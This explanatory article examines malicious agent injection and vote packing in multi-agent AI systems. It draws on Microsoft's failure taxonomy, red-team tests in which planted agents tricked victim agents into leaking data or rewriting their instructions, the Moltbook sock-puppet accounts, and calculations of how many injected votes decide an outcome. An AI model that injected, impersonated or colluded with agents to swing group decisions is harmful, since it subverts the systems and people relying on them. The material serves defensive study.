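# Malicious agent injection and vote manipulation in multi-agent systems

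## How groups of AI agents vote, and what agent injection means

Malicious agent injection is an attack in which someone adds their own agents to a system of several AI agents. If the group decides by voting, each added agent gets a vote, and an attacker who adds enough of them can choose the result without tampering with the existing agents. Ballot stuffing and fake accounts that inflate a product's ratings work in much the same way, but here the voters are software, which is easy to copy.

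An AI agent here is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) with instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a mail account. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on a task and exchange messages. They eventually disagree, so the system needs a way to turn several answers into one.

### Why designers let agents vote

Language models make mistakes, and the same model can give two different answers to the same question. A simple remedy is to collect several answers and take the most common one. This works when the wrong answers differ from each other, so that the right answer gets the most votes. If five agents multiply two long numbers, and three return the same product while the other two each return a different number, the three are probably right. Agreement is weaker evidence when the agents tend to make the same mistake, as copies of a single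 model may, and it is no evidence when it comes from planted agents that settled on their answer beforehand.

In multi-agent debate, a more elaborate method, agents draft answers, read one another's drafts, respond for some rounds, and then vote. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, measured how much the decision rule contributes to the result. They ran groups of three agents on Meta's 2024 model Llama 3, gave each agent an automatically generated expert persona, and changed only the decision rule between runs. On MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, the smaller version of the model scored 25.8% alone, 29.5% when prompted to reason step by step, and 55.2% when three agents discussed the case and then voted. On StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of inference, the same three figures were 51.7%, 55.5% and 58.5%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, discussion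 and voting scored 53.3%, barely more than the 53.1% for one model reasoning step by step. The size of the gain varied widely across these tests and may not carry over to current models.

Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the group size from one to ten agents on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose slightly as the group grew and fell slightly with extra rounds of discussion before the vote. This gives designers some reason to add agents rather than discussion, and so to make it easy for agents to join, which also makes it easier for an attacker to inject malicious ones.

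### The rules, and what counts as agreement

Suppose nine agents review a proposed change to a program. Four vote to accept it, three vote to reject it, and two want more tests first. Under *plurality*, the option with the most votes wins, so the group accepts the change although five agents wanted something else. A *simple majority* requires more than half the votes, here at least five, so no option wins. If the two agents who wanted tests switch to accepting after more discussion, the change has six votes. That is a simple majority, and it also meets a two-thirds *supermajority* rule. A supermajority is any threshold above a simple majority but below the whole group. *Unanimity* requires all nine votes, so any one of the three remaining opponents can block the change. A *quorum* is the minimum number of agents that must take part. If the rules require seven and only six reply before the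 deadline, the vote is void even if all six agree.

Writers on AI agents often say "majority voting" when they mean plurality voting. Kaesberg and colleagues use "simple voting" to mean plurality voting with another round of discussion after a tie. They also tested three ballots that let agents express more than a single choice. In ranked voting, each agent orders the proposals from best to worst; in cumulative voting, it divides up to 25 points among them; and in approval voting, it can vote for as many as it likes. Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases, because the agents often approved everything.

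In all of these methods, the agents cast ballots on several proposals and the system tallies them. Agents can also reach agreement through discussion. They work towards one shared answer, each states whether it agrees with the previous message, and the discussion stops once enough of them agree. Kaesberg and colleagues set this threshold at more than 50%, more than 66%, or all of the agents. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the word "consensus" only for the method in which agents deliberate until all of them hold the same answer, and gives that method a share of 20.6% in its classification. The survey also describes systems in which a judge settles the debate, though this can still involve voting. In one of them, Auto-Arena, the judge is a committee that decides by majority vote.

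The share of agents that must agree matters to an attacker as much as the voting method does. If a discussion ends when a majority agrees, injected agents can supply that agreement by endorsing one another. If it ends only when everyone agrees, they have to persuade every honest agent (an agent that pursues the group's stated task, whether or not its answer is right). However, a single injected agent can then prevent any decision.

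Neither voting nor agreement through discussion is more accurate on every task. Kaesberg and colleagues report that voting did better on reasoning tasks by an average of 13.2 percentage points, while agreement through discussion did better on knowledge tasks by 2.8. The reasoning gap varied widely, from 0.2 points on StrategyQA to 26.4 on MuSR, and the knowledge gap is about as large as the spread between repeated runs. They also argue that agreement through discussion is harder for any single agent to manipulate, since several agents have to endorse a statement before it stands. That is plausible for one malicious agent, but the argument doesn't cover a group of agents that coordinate to endorse the same false statement. The agents in these comparisons were also all trying to solve the task.

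### Agent injection in Microsoft's taxonomy

The standard definition of "agent injection" comes from a taxonomy of AI agent failures that Microsoft released in April 2025. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, compiled failures from its tests of Microsoft's own agents, had other teams in the company vet the list, and interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse. It classifies agent injection as a security failure unique to agents.

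*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, defines agent injection as the "introduction of new malicious agents into an existing multi-agent system" to perform a malicious action or harm the system. In one of its two scenarios, an attacker adds ten new agents to a system that decides "on a consensus basis" and instructs each of them to vote the same way. The added votes tilt the system heavily towards one outcome every time it runs.

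"Consensus" here includes counting votes, so it is broader than the survey's usage. It covers any outcome that a group of agents decides by voting or by talking until they agree. The scenario doesn't specify how many agents the system had to begin with or which decision rule it used, and whether ten votes are enough depends on both. In the scenario, the attacker acts once, but the added agents keep voting in every later decision until someone removes them.

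The other scenario does not involve a vote. An attacker gains access to the code that defines the system and adds an agent that reveals confidential data whenever a user asks a particular question. This attack needs only one malicious agent, while packing a vote takes several.

Bryan and colleagues say injection is likely when users have direct and broad access to the agents and the system allows new agents to join. Many systems don't allow new agents to join. If a developer writes five agents into a program and provides no way to add a sixth, an attacker would first have to change the program. The altered-code scenario involves such a change, so the two conditions are better read as describing where the attack is easy than as strict requirements.

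Three neighbouring entries in the taxonomy are easy to confuse with injection:

- *Agent compromise* turns an agent that already belongs to the system. In the whitepaper's example, an attacker uses a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules) to tell an agent to reject all future requests. The agent's instructions change accordingly, and the next user meets a refusal.
- *Agent impersonation* does add an agent, but one that passes for an existing member. An attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one of that name, and work meant for the genuine agent goes to the false one.
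- *Agent provisioning poisoning* corrupts the process that creates new agents. An attacker who has got into that process adds a step that appends text to each new agent's standing instructions. The text acts as a backdoor, which opens only when a user's request contains a certain pattern.

In a vote, injection differs from compromise mainly in that it adds voters, whereas compromise changes the vote of an existing agent. An impersonator aims to take over another agent's work, and Bryan and colleagues expect it to do less damage than a compromised agent. Their definition of provisioning poisoning overlaps with injection because it also covers using the provisioning process to deploy an agent that is malicious from the start. A corrupted provisioning process could create a bloc of voters, all with valid credentials.

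### One party, many identities

Ten agents under one attacker's control look like ten participants. In computer security, this is called a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain influence that should require many parties. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the term in or before 2002, after the book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. John Douceur used the term as the title of a 2002 paper, which also proved how hard the attack is to rule out. The original setting was peer-to-peer networks, because they let strangers' computers join and often treat each new identity as a new party.

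Injection and Sybil attacks overlap. The ten voters are both injected agents and a Sybil attack, while the lone agent that leaks data is only an injected agent, because its attack doesn't depend on passing for several parties. A system is more vulnerable to a Sybil attack when identities are easy to create, when it accepts input from participants nobody trustworthy vouches for, and when it treats all participants alike. A group of agents with open registration and one vote per agent has all of these weaknesses.

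### Version 2.0 and the record so far

In June 2026 Microsoft brought out version 2.0 of the taxonomy. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version as largely forward-looking and the second as the product of a year of attacks on agents in actual use. The revision adds seven failure modes:

- compromise of the plugins and other outside components that agents rely on
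- hijacking of an agent's goal
- escalation of trust between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- contamination of a long session by material that an attacker slips in early
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools
- disclosure of a system's inner design

None of them is specifically about packing a vote. The closest is trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and the agent that assigns work believes it without checking.

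The recommendations on identity became stricter. In the first version, Bryan and colleagues wanted each agent to have a unique identifier so that developers could assign permissions and trace actions. Microsoft now asks developers to establish identity cryptographically in high-risk settings, issue credentials when they create an agent, and attach a verifiable identity claim to every message between agents. These measures would stop the false "security_agent". They would do less against ten agents that joined through the regular process, because each would hold a valid credential. A credential shows which agent sent a message, but unless it also identifies who controls that agent, the system cannot detect that one party controls all ten voters.

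Microsoft's account of the update lists agent injection among the failures that the first version identified, but not among the findings from the year of tests. Testers most consistently exploited the step at which a human approves an agent's action. They also often succeeded with instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and with hostile content planted in its memory. Microsoft reports that the tests confirmed some of the first version's predictions and falsified others, but does not specify which. Pete Bryan, who led the work on the taxonomy, discussed priorities in *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), a press article from the month after the first release. He named agent compromise, hidden instructions, bypassed human approval and poisoned memory as the more immediate challenges, and did not include injection.

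The closest thing to an observed case is in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), which reports attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person or organisation (its principal). In one test, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names through the standard procedure. Each wrote to a victim agent about the same invented audit and referred it to the other two for confirmation, so every attempt to check the story led back to the attacker. Many agents complied. One received the three messages within eight seconds and replied with a list of five agents it had been corresponding with and summaries of the conversations. Another ran a function that wrote the attacker's text into its own standing instructions.

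This test shows that outsiders' agents can enter a working system by ordinary registration, and that some of the agents already there will mistake three accounts for three independent sources. Microsoft Research does not report a success rate, and the test is not an instance of the ten-agent scenario because the platform did not make decisions by counting votes.

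## How an attacker gets extra agents into the group

An agent affects a vote only when a program counts its reply. Before that, someone has to create the agent, a registry or configuration file has to list it, and an orchestrator (the program or lead agent that hands out work and collects the results) has to find it and give it the task. A check at any of these steps could stop an injected agent. But most checks test whether an agent works and what it is allowed to do, and provide little information about who controls it.

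### From creation to a counted vote

Take the nine agents that review a change to a program, and suppose the orchestrator recruits them from a registry open to outside developers.

Creating an agent requires a model, some instructions and a computer to run them on. One design can produce any number of running copies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, treats each copy as a separate agent because it has its own context. Usually nobody checks anything when an agent is created. A company that hosts agents could, since it has the account and payment details behind each one, but an attacker who runs agents on their own machine has no host.

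The registry records the agent's name, a description of what it does, and its address. The registry's operator can easily confirm that the name is free and the address works. It is harder to find out whether the same person already owns many other agents, and an operator who wants the registry to look widely used has little reason to check.

Next, the orchestrator searches the registry for agents that review code, relying on descriptions that the agents' owners wrote. The operator of the registry or of the review group could test whether each agent is as capable as its description claims, but a malicious agent can pass by reviewing code competently until the vote the attacker wants to change.

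When the orchestrator admits agents, it chooses among those that match and gives them access to the files they need. Access controls determine what an agent may read or change, but not whether it should have a vote or whether its owner already has one. The group's operator is best placed to set the rule for who gets a vote, because only the operator knows that the replies will become votes.

Finally, a program tallies the replies. It may check that each reply is in the right format and that no agent has replied twice, but it typically doesn't receive the names of the agents' owners. Even if a registry verifies every owner, this doesn't protect the vote unless the tallying program also receives each owner's identity. If the program extracts votes from a shared transcript, it may even count a single message as votes from several agents.

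### Who governs the agents

Who can carry out these checks depends on who runs the system. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any rule. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under common rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from an intermediary such as an online marketplace. In *open environments*, agents interact with strangers' agents, and no central body governs them all.

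The table below applies these tiers to the four main routes into a group.

| Route | One organisation | Federation | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users register agents | Staff can, if the platform allows it | Members can, under the shared rules | Anyone can |
| Someone edits the file or code that defines the system | Staff or an intruder | Staff of any member, or of the company that runs the shared platform | Staff or an intruder at each separate deployer |
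| An orchestrator recruits from a directory | Only from an internal list, unless it may search outside | From the members' shared directory | From public listings |
| Agents create further agents | The organisation can cap them | Each member caps its own, or the shared rules do | No common cap |

A company can misjudge its own tier. Reid and colleagues warn that once a customer sends an agent to a service built for humans, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't govern. For example, if the company ranks software faults by the number of customers who report them, an outsider with many agents can vote in what the company regards as an internal process.

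### Registration by users

The easiest way for an attacker to add agents is to register them as any other user would. Microsoft Research's attacker registered three agents this way on an internal platform. An organisation that runs its own platform can tie each agent to a staff account and limit how many agents each person may register.

Members of a federation need to cooperate to identify who is behind each agent. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system that links every agent to a principal whom any other participant can verify. Such a system would show when ten agents belong to one member, but the federation would still have to decide whether all ten may vote.

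In open environments, no one has the authority to issue identities to everyone. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have no incentive to identify agents they don't control, and no comparable issuer exists for agents that people host themselves, so an agent that misbehaves can return under a new name.

### Edits to the file or code

If a developer lists the agents in a configuration file or in the program itself, an attacker may be able to add another with only a few lines. The attacker needs write access, which an employee may already have or an intruder may steal. In an open-source project, an outsider can also propose the edit and wait for a maintainer to approve it. Reid and colleagues report that contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, already use coding agents to write much of its code. A contributor may therefore submit lines they haven't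 read closely.

Code review can work well against this route because the extra agents are listed in the file, but the reviewer has to realise that a longer list may also mean more agents whose votes count.

Components from outside are harder to monitor. Microsoft lists plugin registries and prompt templates among the places where hostile instructions can enter a system, and cites 336 malicious plugins found in OpenClaw's marketplace, some of which stole credentials. Microsoft does not report any that added voters, but a template that sets up a team of reviewers could include a few extra reviewers. Microsoft advises keeping an inventory of these components, pinning their versions and monitoring them for changes.

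An attacker who can rewrite the whole program can change the tally directly and does not need extra voters. Adding agents makes more sense for an attacker who can edit only the list of agents, or who wants the result to look like an ordinary vote.

### Recruitment from public directories

An orchestrator can also recruit agents it has never worked with. Reid and colleagues describe an early version of this in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. The agents added themselves to public directories so outside agents could find them. Agents also consult directories of tools, which are filling with machine-written entries. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship rising from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

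When the orchestrator picks agents from a directory, the attacker needs a large share of the matching entries, but it doesn't matter which of the attacker's agents are picked. Suppose twelve honest agents match a request, an attacker registers twenty-four more that also match, and the orchestrator picks five at random. The attacker then has about an 81% chance of getting at least three of the five places.

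The orchestrator could instead favour agents with a good record. Project NANDA, based at MIT, is building a registry that would list each agent's scores for accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Reid and colleagues point out that if the scores come from agents' reports about one another, the agents can collude to inflate them, and no operator is responsible for the integrity of the scores.

### Agents that create further agents

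Commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. A worker normally returns its result to the agent that started it and has no vote. But if the system counts each worker as a full member, an attacker who compromises one agent can inject ten more by having it start ten workers.

The usual safeguard is to restrict what a new agent may do. Reid and colleagues recommend giving it narrower authority than its parent and checking that authority again at every sensitive action. Otherwise, an agent that lacks permission for an action can delegate it to a second agent, or create one to do it, and the second agent will tend to treat the request as legitimate. Designers could treat voting as one of these sensitive actions, since an agent can be allowed to work on a task without being allowed to vote on it.

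Worker agents can also keep running after someone shuts down the agent that created them. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the shutdown signal to the workers, giving each a time limit, and capping how many run at once. A cap that prevents runaway costs may still be too high to protect a vote. For example, twenty workers might be reasonable for a large coding task, but they would outvote nine reviewers.

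### When an agent's position is its only identity

Some systems identify an agent only by its place in the workflow. If the third step belongs to a reviewer, the orchestrator treats whatever answers at that step as the reviewer. An attacker can exploit this during retries. When a call fails, the orchestrator calls the same position again without verifying that the same process answers. If the attacker's process responds there in the expected format, later agents accept its output as genuine. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this attack silent agent substitution in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*.

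Bappy and colleagues looked for this weakness in TRAIL, a benchmark of 147 traces (step-by-step logs of agents at work) in which people had labelled 836 errors. They attributed 131 of these errors, in 77 traces, to the missing identity check. In 45 traces, agents repeated a tool call after an error without verifying that the second call reached the same endpoint. These were ordinary runs with no attacker, so the 45 traces are evidence of a missing check, not of actual substitutions.

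Part of the count concerns tools rather than other agents. The weakness appeared in 83.9% of the traces from SWE-Bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, and in 44.0% of those from GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The SWE-Bench runs used only one agent, so there was no other agent for an attacker to replace. All 147 traces received a perfect security score under TRAIL's own rubric. Bappy and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations miss the weakness, although one might also expect a high security score when nobody attacks.

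They then tested substitution in a pipeline of ten agents, replacing up to two of the three agents that worked in parallel. An attack counted as successful if later agents accepted the false output and passed it on. The success rate was 76% to 78% across GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Substitution harmed final answers less than the other attacks in the study did, because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the false material. Even so, the pipeline recovered from at most 22% of successful substitutions.

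Bappy and colleagues argue that a pipeline's structure matters much more than the choice of model. This is convincing for identity checks, because a model cannot tell from a message's text which process sent it. Their comparison of attacks is less reliable. They call prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent retrieves) the most effective of their four attacks, but its reported success rate of 61% to 72% is the lowest.

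If each position has one vote, substituting a false agent for a genuine one works like compromising an agent. The attacker takes over existing votes and adds none, so controlling a majority of the nine reviewers would require replacing five of them. In some pipelines, one false agent is enough because the orchestrator accepts a single agent's answer without consulting the others. Signed credentials could expose the substitution, unless the attacker has also stolen the genuine agent's key.

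### What happened on Moltbook

The best-documented example of open registration is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that was modelled on Reddit and drew wide attention in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote. The site ranks posts by score, so votes affect what other agents read, but they don't decide the outcome of a shared task.

In the original investigation, *Hacking Moltbook*, the cybersecurity company Wiz gained access to the site's database through a configuration error. The database held 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit how quickly agents could be registered, so a simple program could have registered millions of them. It also had no way to verify whether an "agent" was an AI or a person using a script.

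The average number of agents per owner is probably misleading. According to figures Gizmodo reports from Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher who independently found the same database error, just over 16,000 accounts had completed verification and 1.47 million had not. The 17,000 owners may therefore roughly match the verified accounts, with no confirmed owner for the rest. The AI Times, a less established outlet, reports that Wiz's researcher Gal Nagli had an agent register 500,000 accounts in one run to demonstrate the missing limit. If so, that run produced about a third of the total. This would confirm that one party could easily obtain a huge number of identities, but it would also make the total poor evidence of how many people did so maliciously.

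*Form Without Function* (2026) found that 53.9% of Moltbook posts received no upvotes, so a few extra accounts could have been enough to lift a post above most others in the rankings. Getting such accounts onto the site was also easy. A researcher at the security company Tenable (2026) built a tool that could post, follow accounts and upvote random comments, then registered several accounts that posed as agents, and at first no one seemed to notice.

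Attackers could also get votes without adding any agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) records a post that urged other agents to cast three upvotes immediately. Reid and colleagues cite a separate assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in material that agents read on the site. Zenity Labs describes a post that attracted real upvotes by claiming to have many already, although some agents recognised the trick and explained it in their comments.

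An attacker could also raise a score in other ways. The exposed database contained every registered agent's credentials, so an intruder could have used existing accounts. Wiz was also able to alter existing posts, and concluded that the integrity of votes and karma (the site's reputation score) was in question for the period of the exposure. The AI Times mentions another flaw that let bots inflate these figures by exploiting the timing of requests. In one record Wiz published, an agent has 502,223 karma but only 18 followers. Extra accounts, hijacked accounts, altered data or the timing flaw could each produce a number like that, so a suspicious score alone does not prove that someone injected agents.

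The evidence of coordinated accounts in general is better. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) links clusters of puppet accounts to leaked credentials and the promotion of cryptocurrency tokens, and suggests that a small number of operators ran them. Posts about cryptocurrency scored lower than other posts, which the study interprets as some resistance from the site's voting system, but not enough to prevent coordinated activity on this scale.

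In early February 2026, Moltbook introduced a CAPTCHA to verify agents. Such a test may exclude people who pose as agents, but an attacker's extra accounts will probably pass it if they are run by AI agents.

### The record of real cases

None of these investigations confirms a case in which an attacker added agents to a deployed system and used their votes to decide an outcome. Moltbook had the conditions for such an attack. In blockchain registries, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (2026) flagged 59.2% to 90.6% of reviewers as probable Sybils, depending on the chain, but those reviewers gave ratings rather than voting on a group decision.

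One likely reason for the lack of cases is that attackers have had few votes to target. Reid and colleagues consulted companies including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, and found that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026. Where customer-facing systems did combine several agents, one usually handed the query to another, and often only one was active at a time. Because so few systems hold votes, the lack of cases is little evidence of how well a voting system would resist an attack.

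Cases may also go unreported. Public databases of AI incidents mostly record harms that are already public, and companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about failures they find internally. Reid and colleagues think the failures most useful for governance are systematically under-represented.

Researchers have also paid less attention to this area. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026 and sorted them by which part of the system is attacked and how long the attack takes to unfold. Only 9 of 144 classifications were in the categories for slow-acting threats to coordination between agents, their wider ecosystem and their governance. Chu did the sorting alone, and the exact counts are uncertain. The search also largely excluded vendors' security advisories and red-team reports,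 where a first confirmed case might well appear.

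## How many added votes decide an outcome

Nobody has confirmed an attack that added malicious agents to a real vote, but the number of added votes an attacker would need is simple to calculate. It depends on the size of the group, the decision rule, and how many honest agents would vote for the attacker's option anyway.

### Two options

Suppose n honest agents choose between two options by simple majority. W of them mistakenly vote for the attacker's option, and the other n − W vote against it. The attacker then injects m agents that all vote the same way. The attacker's option now has W + m votes, so it wins when W + m is greater than n − W, which simplifies to:

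*m* > *n* − 2*W*

Each honest agent that mistakenly votes for the attacker's answer reduces the number of votes the attacker must add by two, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If nine honest agents all vote correctly, the attacker needs ten added votes to win outright. If two of them make this mistake, six are enough.

An attacker rarely knows W in advance, but can estimate the chance of winning. Suppose each of the nine honest agents is right with probability 0.8, and they err independently. The probability that exactly k of them err is C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9−k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of nine. With six injected votes, the attacker wins if at least two honest agents err. The probability of no errors is 0.8^9, or 13.4%, and the probability of exactly one is 9 × 0.2 × 0.8^8, or 30.2%, so the attacker has a 56.4% chance of winning.

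| Injected votes | Honest errors the attacker needs | Chance that the attacker's option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 9% |
| 4 | 3 | 26% |
| 6 | 2 | 56% |
| 8 | 1 | 87% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

With six injected agents, the honest agents outnumber the attacker's by nine to six, but they lose more often than they win because their own errors add to the attacker's votes. These figures assume that the honest agents vote without seeing the injected votes. The table omits odd numbers of injected agents because they can produce ties. For example, if there are nine injected votes and nine correct ones, the tie-breaking rule decides the result.

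In larger groups, the honest agents' lead for the right answer averages n(2p − 1) votes, where n is the number of honest agents and p is each agent's accuracy. A hundred honest agents with an accuracy of 0.8 lead by about 60 votes, so an attacker needs about 60 injected agents, or 37.5% of all voters. At an accuracy of 0.6, the lead is only about 20 votes, so the attacker needs about 20 injected agents, or a sixth of all voters.

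At an accuracy of 0.5, the honest votes are coin flips and their average lead is zero, so the attacker only has to overcome chance variation, which grows with the square root of n. Ten injected votes added to a hundred honest ones win about 82% of the time.

Voting researchers found the same square-root pattern long before language models. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) considers n agents that have already voted and m more that join to change the result. It cites a proof by Procaccia and Rosenschein that the newcomers' chance of changing the result tends to zero if m grows more slowly than √n, and to one if m grows faster. The proof covers most rules that award points to options, under a wide variety of assumptions about how the first n agents vote. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) found a similar threshold for a rule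 that repeatedly eliminates the weakest option and transfers its votes. A bloc of about √n identical votes could make a randomly chosen option win about half the time.

These results apply best when the honest agents are almost evenly split. If most honest agents favour one answer, the attacker's bloc has to grow in proportion to the group, as in the example with 60 votes. An attacker who can choose when to act would therefore wait for a question that divides the honest agents.

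### More than two options

Under plurality, the attacker's option only has to beat the strongest rival. If that rival has L honest votes, m must be greater than L − W. With two options, L equals n − W, which gives the earlier formula.

Suppose nine honest agents split 4–3–2 over three options. Under plurality voting, an attacker can make the weakest option win by adding three votes, which gives it five to the leader's four. Five of twelve votes is not a majority, so the attacker would need to add six if the rule required more than half. A supermajority rule would raise the number further.

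The number of votes an attacker needs also depends on how honest agents' errors spread over the options. An error that goes to the attacker's option lowers that number by two, while an error that goes to another wrong option lowers it by at most one. If the nine agents with an accuracy of 0.8 scatter their wrong answers so widely that none lands on the attacker's option, six injected votes win only about 9% of the time, compared with 56% when there are two options.

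Scattered wrong answers protect the group only if enough agents find the right one. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) points out that voters rarely agree when there are many possible answers. If voters are equally likely to choose any option, the chance that two agree is roughly one divided by the number of options, plus a little because they share evidence. It gives the example of medical diagnosis with more than 100 candidate diseases. Doctors' or models' guesses would cluster on the plausible diseases, so the assumption that all options are equally likely is pessimistic. But if nine honest agents did give nine different answers, two injected votes for a tenth answer would win.

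### Microsoft's ten agents

Microsoft's scenario does not specify the size of the original group, so the next table applies the two-option formula to ten injected votes for four group sizes.

| Honest agents | Injected share of all votes | Honest errors needed | Attacker wins if accuracy is 0.8 | Attacker wins if accuracy is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 53% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
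| 15 | 40% | 3 | 60% | 97% |
| 30 | 25% | 11 | 3% | 71% |

Bryan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who adds ten votes always wins against five or nine honest agents and usually wins against fifteen. Against thirty, the attacker almost always fails on questions that the honest agents find fairly easy, but usually succeeds on hard ones.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves more generally that no rule can resist both a malicious minority and a slight malicious majority if it uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all options alike. For example, ten ballots for A and nine for B could come from ten honest agents and nine malicious ones, in which case A is right, or from nine honest agents and ten malicious ones, in which case B is right. The ballots are identical, so a rule that picks A in the first case must also pick it in the second.

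The proof does not cover rules that give some agents' votes more weight or take agents' reasoning into account. It applies only to votes on completed answers. Some protocols that require agents to reach agreement fail at a much lower threshold, once a third of the participants are malicious.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for adding voters dates from 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the French mathematician Condorcet considered a majority vote between two options. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) lists his assumptions: all voters are equally likely to be right, each is right more often than not, and they decide independently. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. (Odd-sized groups avoid ties.) If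 each agent is right 80% of the time, a group of three is right 90% of the time, and a group of nine is right 98% of the time.

Independence here means that, once the right answer is fixed, one agent's error doesn't change the probability that another agent errs. Injected agents break this assumption because they all vote the same way. They also break the accuracy assumption because they vote for the wrong answer whenever the attacker wants them to.

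Injected agents can reverse the effect described by the Condorcet jury theorem, so that a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong result. This happens if their share of the electorate stays above 1 − 1/(2p) as the group grows, where p is the accuracy of the legitimate agents, because the average voter is then wrong more often than right. The threshold is 37.5% when p is 0.8 and about 17% when p is 0.6.

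Independence also creates a problem in honest groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that it is in fundamental tension with voters' competence. For example, agents that read the same false document will probably err together, so their votes are not independent. One could restore independence by considering only the cases with that document, but in those cases each agent is probably wrong, and adding more agents makes a wrong majority more likely.

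Honest agents often disagree even when they vote independently. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a panel splits with at least two votes on each side. With twenty independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet the panel splits this way about 61% of the time. When accuracy is below 80%, such a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough, which takes six advisers at 60% accuracy and fourteen at 70%. By the same formula, the nine honest agents in the example split about 56% of the time, so a divided vote alone doesn't reveal an injected minority.

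A narrow win is also weaker evidence if some votes may come from an attacker. If independent agents each have an accuracy of 0.8, the odds that a winner with a two-vote lead is right are 16 to 1. But if ten agents vote 6–4 and two of the six are injected, the honest votes are tied at 4–4 and the odds are even.

### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a standard way to discount votes that tend to go together. If the average correlation between the votes is ρ, then n votes carry as much information as this many independent ones:

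effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from how much the group's average vote varies. Each vote counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a single vote has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation adds a term for every pair of votes, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would vary by the same amount.

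Ten uncorrelated agents count as ten independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 votes, and at a correlation of 1 they count as one. However many agents are added, the effective number of votes can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand agents count as fewer than two independent votes.

This measures information, but a voting program counts ballots. An attacker gains from the difference because ten injected agents that follow the same instruction contribute at most one opinion but still get ten votes.

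Correlation among the honest agents' errors can raise the chance that the wrong option wins when few or no votes are injected, and lower it when many are. Suppose the nine agents with an accuracy of 0.8 make errors with a correlation of 0.5. The correlation alone doesn't determine how often a given number of them err, so the figures here also assume that each question has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a common choice for this purpose. Without injected votes, the wrong option wins 17% of the time, compared with 2% when the agents err independently. With four injected votes, it wins 27% of the time, compared with 26% under independence. With six, it wins 34% of the time, compared with 56%.

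When agents' errors are correlated, more votes are unanimous, whether right or wrong. An attacker doesn't need to add any agents if the vote is unanimously wrong, but needs to add ten to overturn a unanimous right vote. An attacker who can add only one or two agents would therefore do better against correlated voters, while one who can add six would do better against independent voters. This assumes that the attacker cannot choose the question. An attacker who can run the same model privately could look for questions it tends to get wrong and act only on those.

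### Measured correlation between models

Designers often hope to get independent votes by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. They measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

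Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this pattern continues, the mistakes that models still make as they improve will be more alike.

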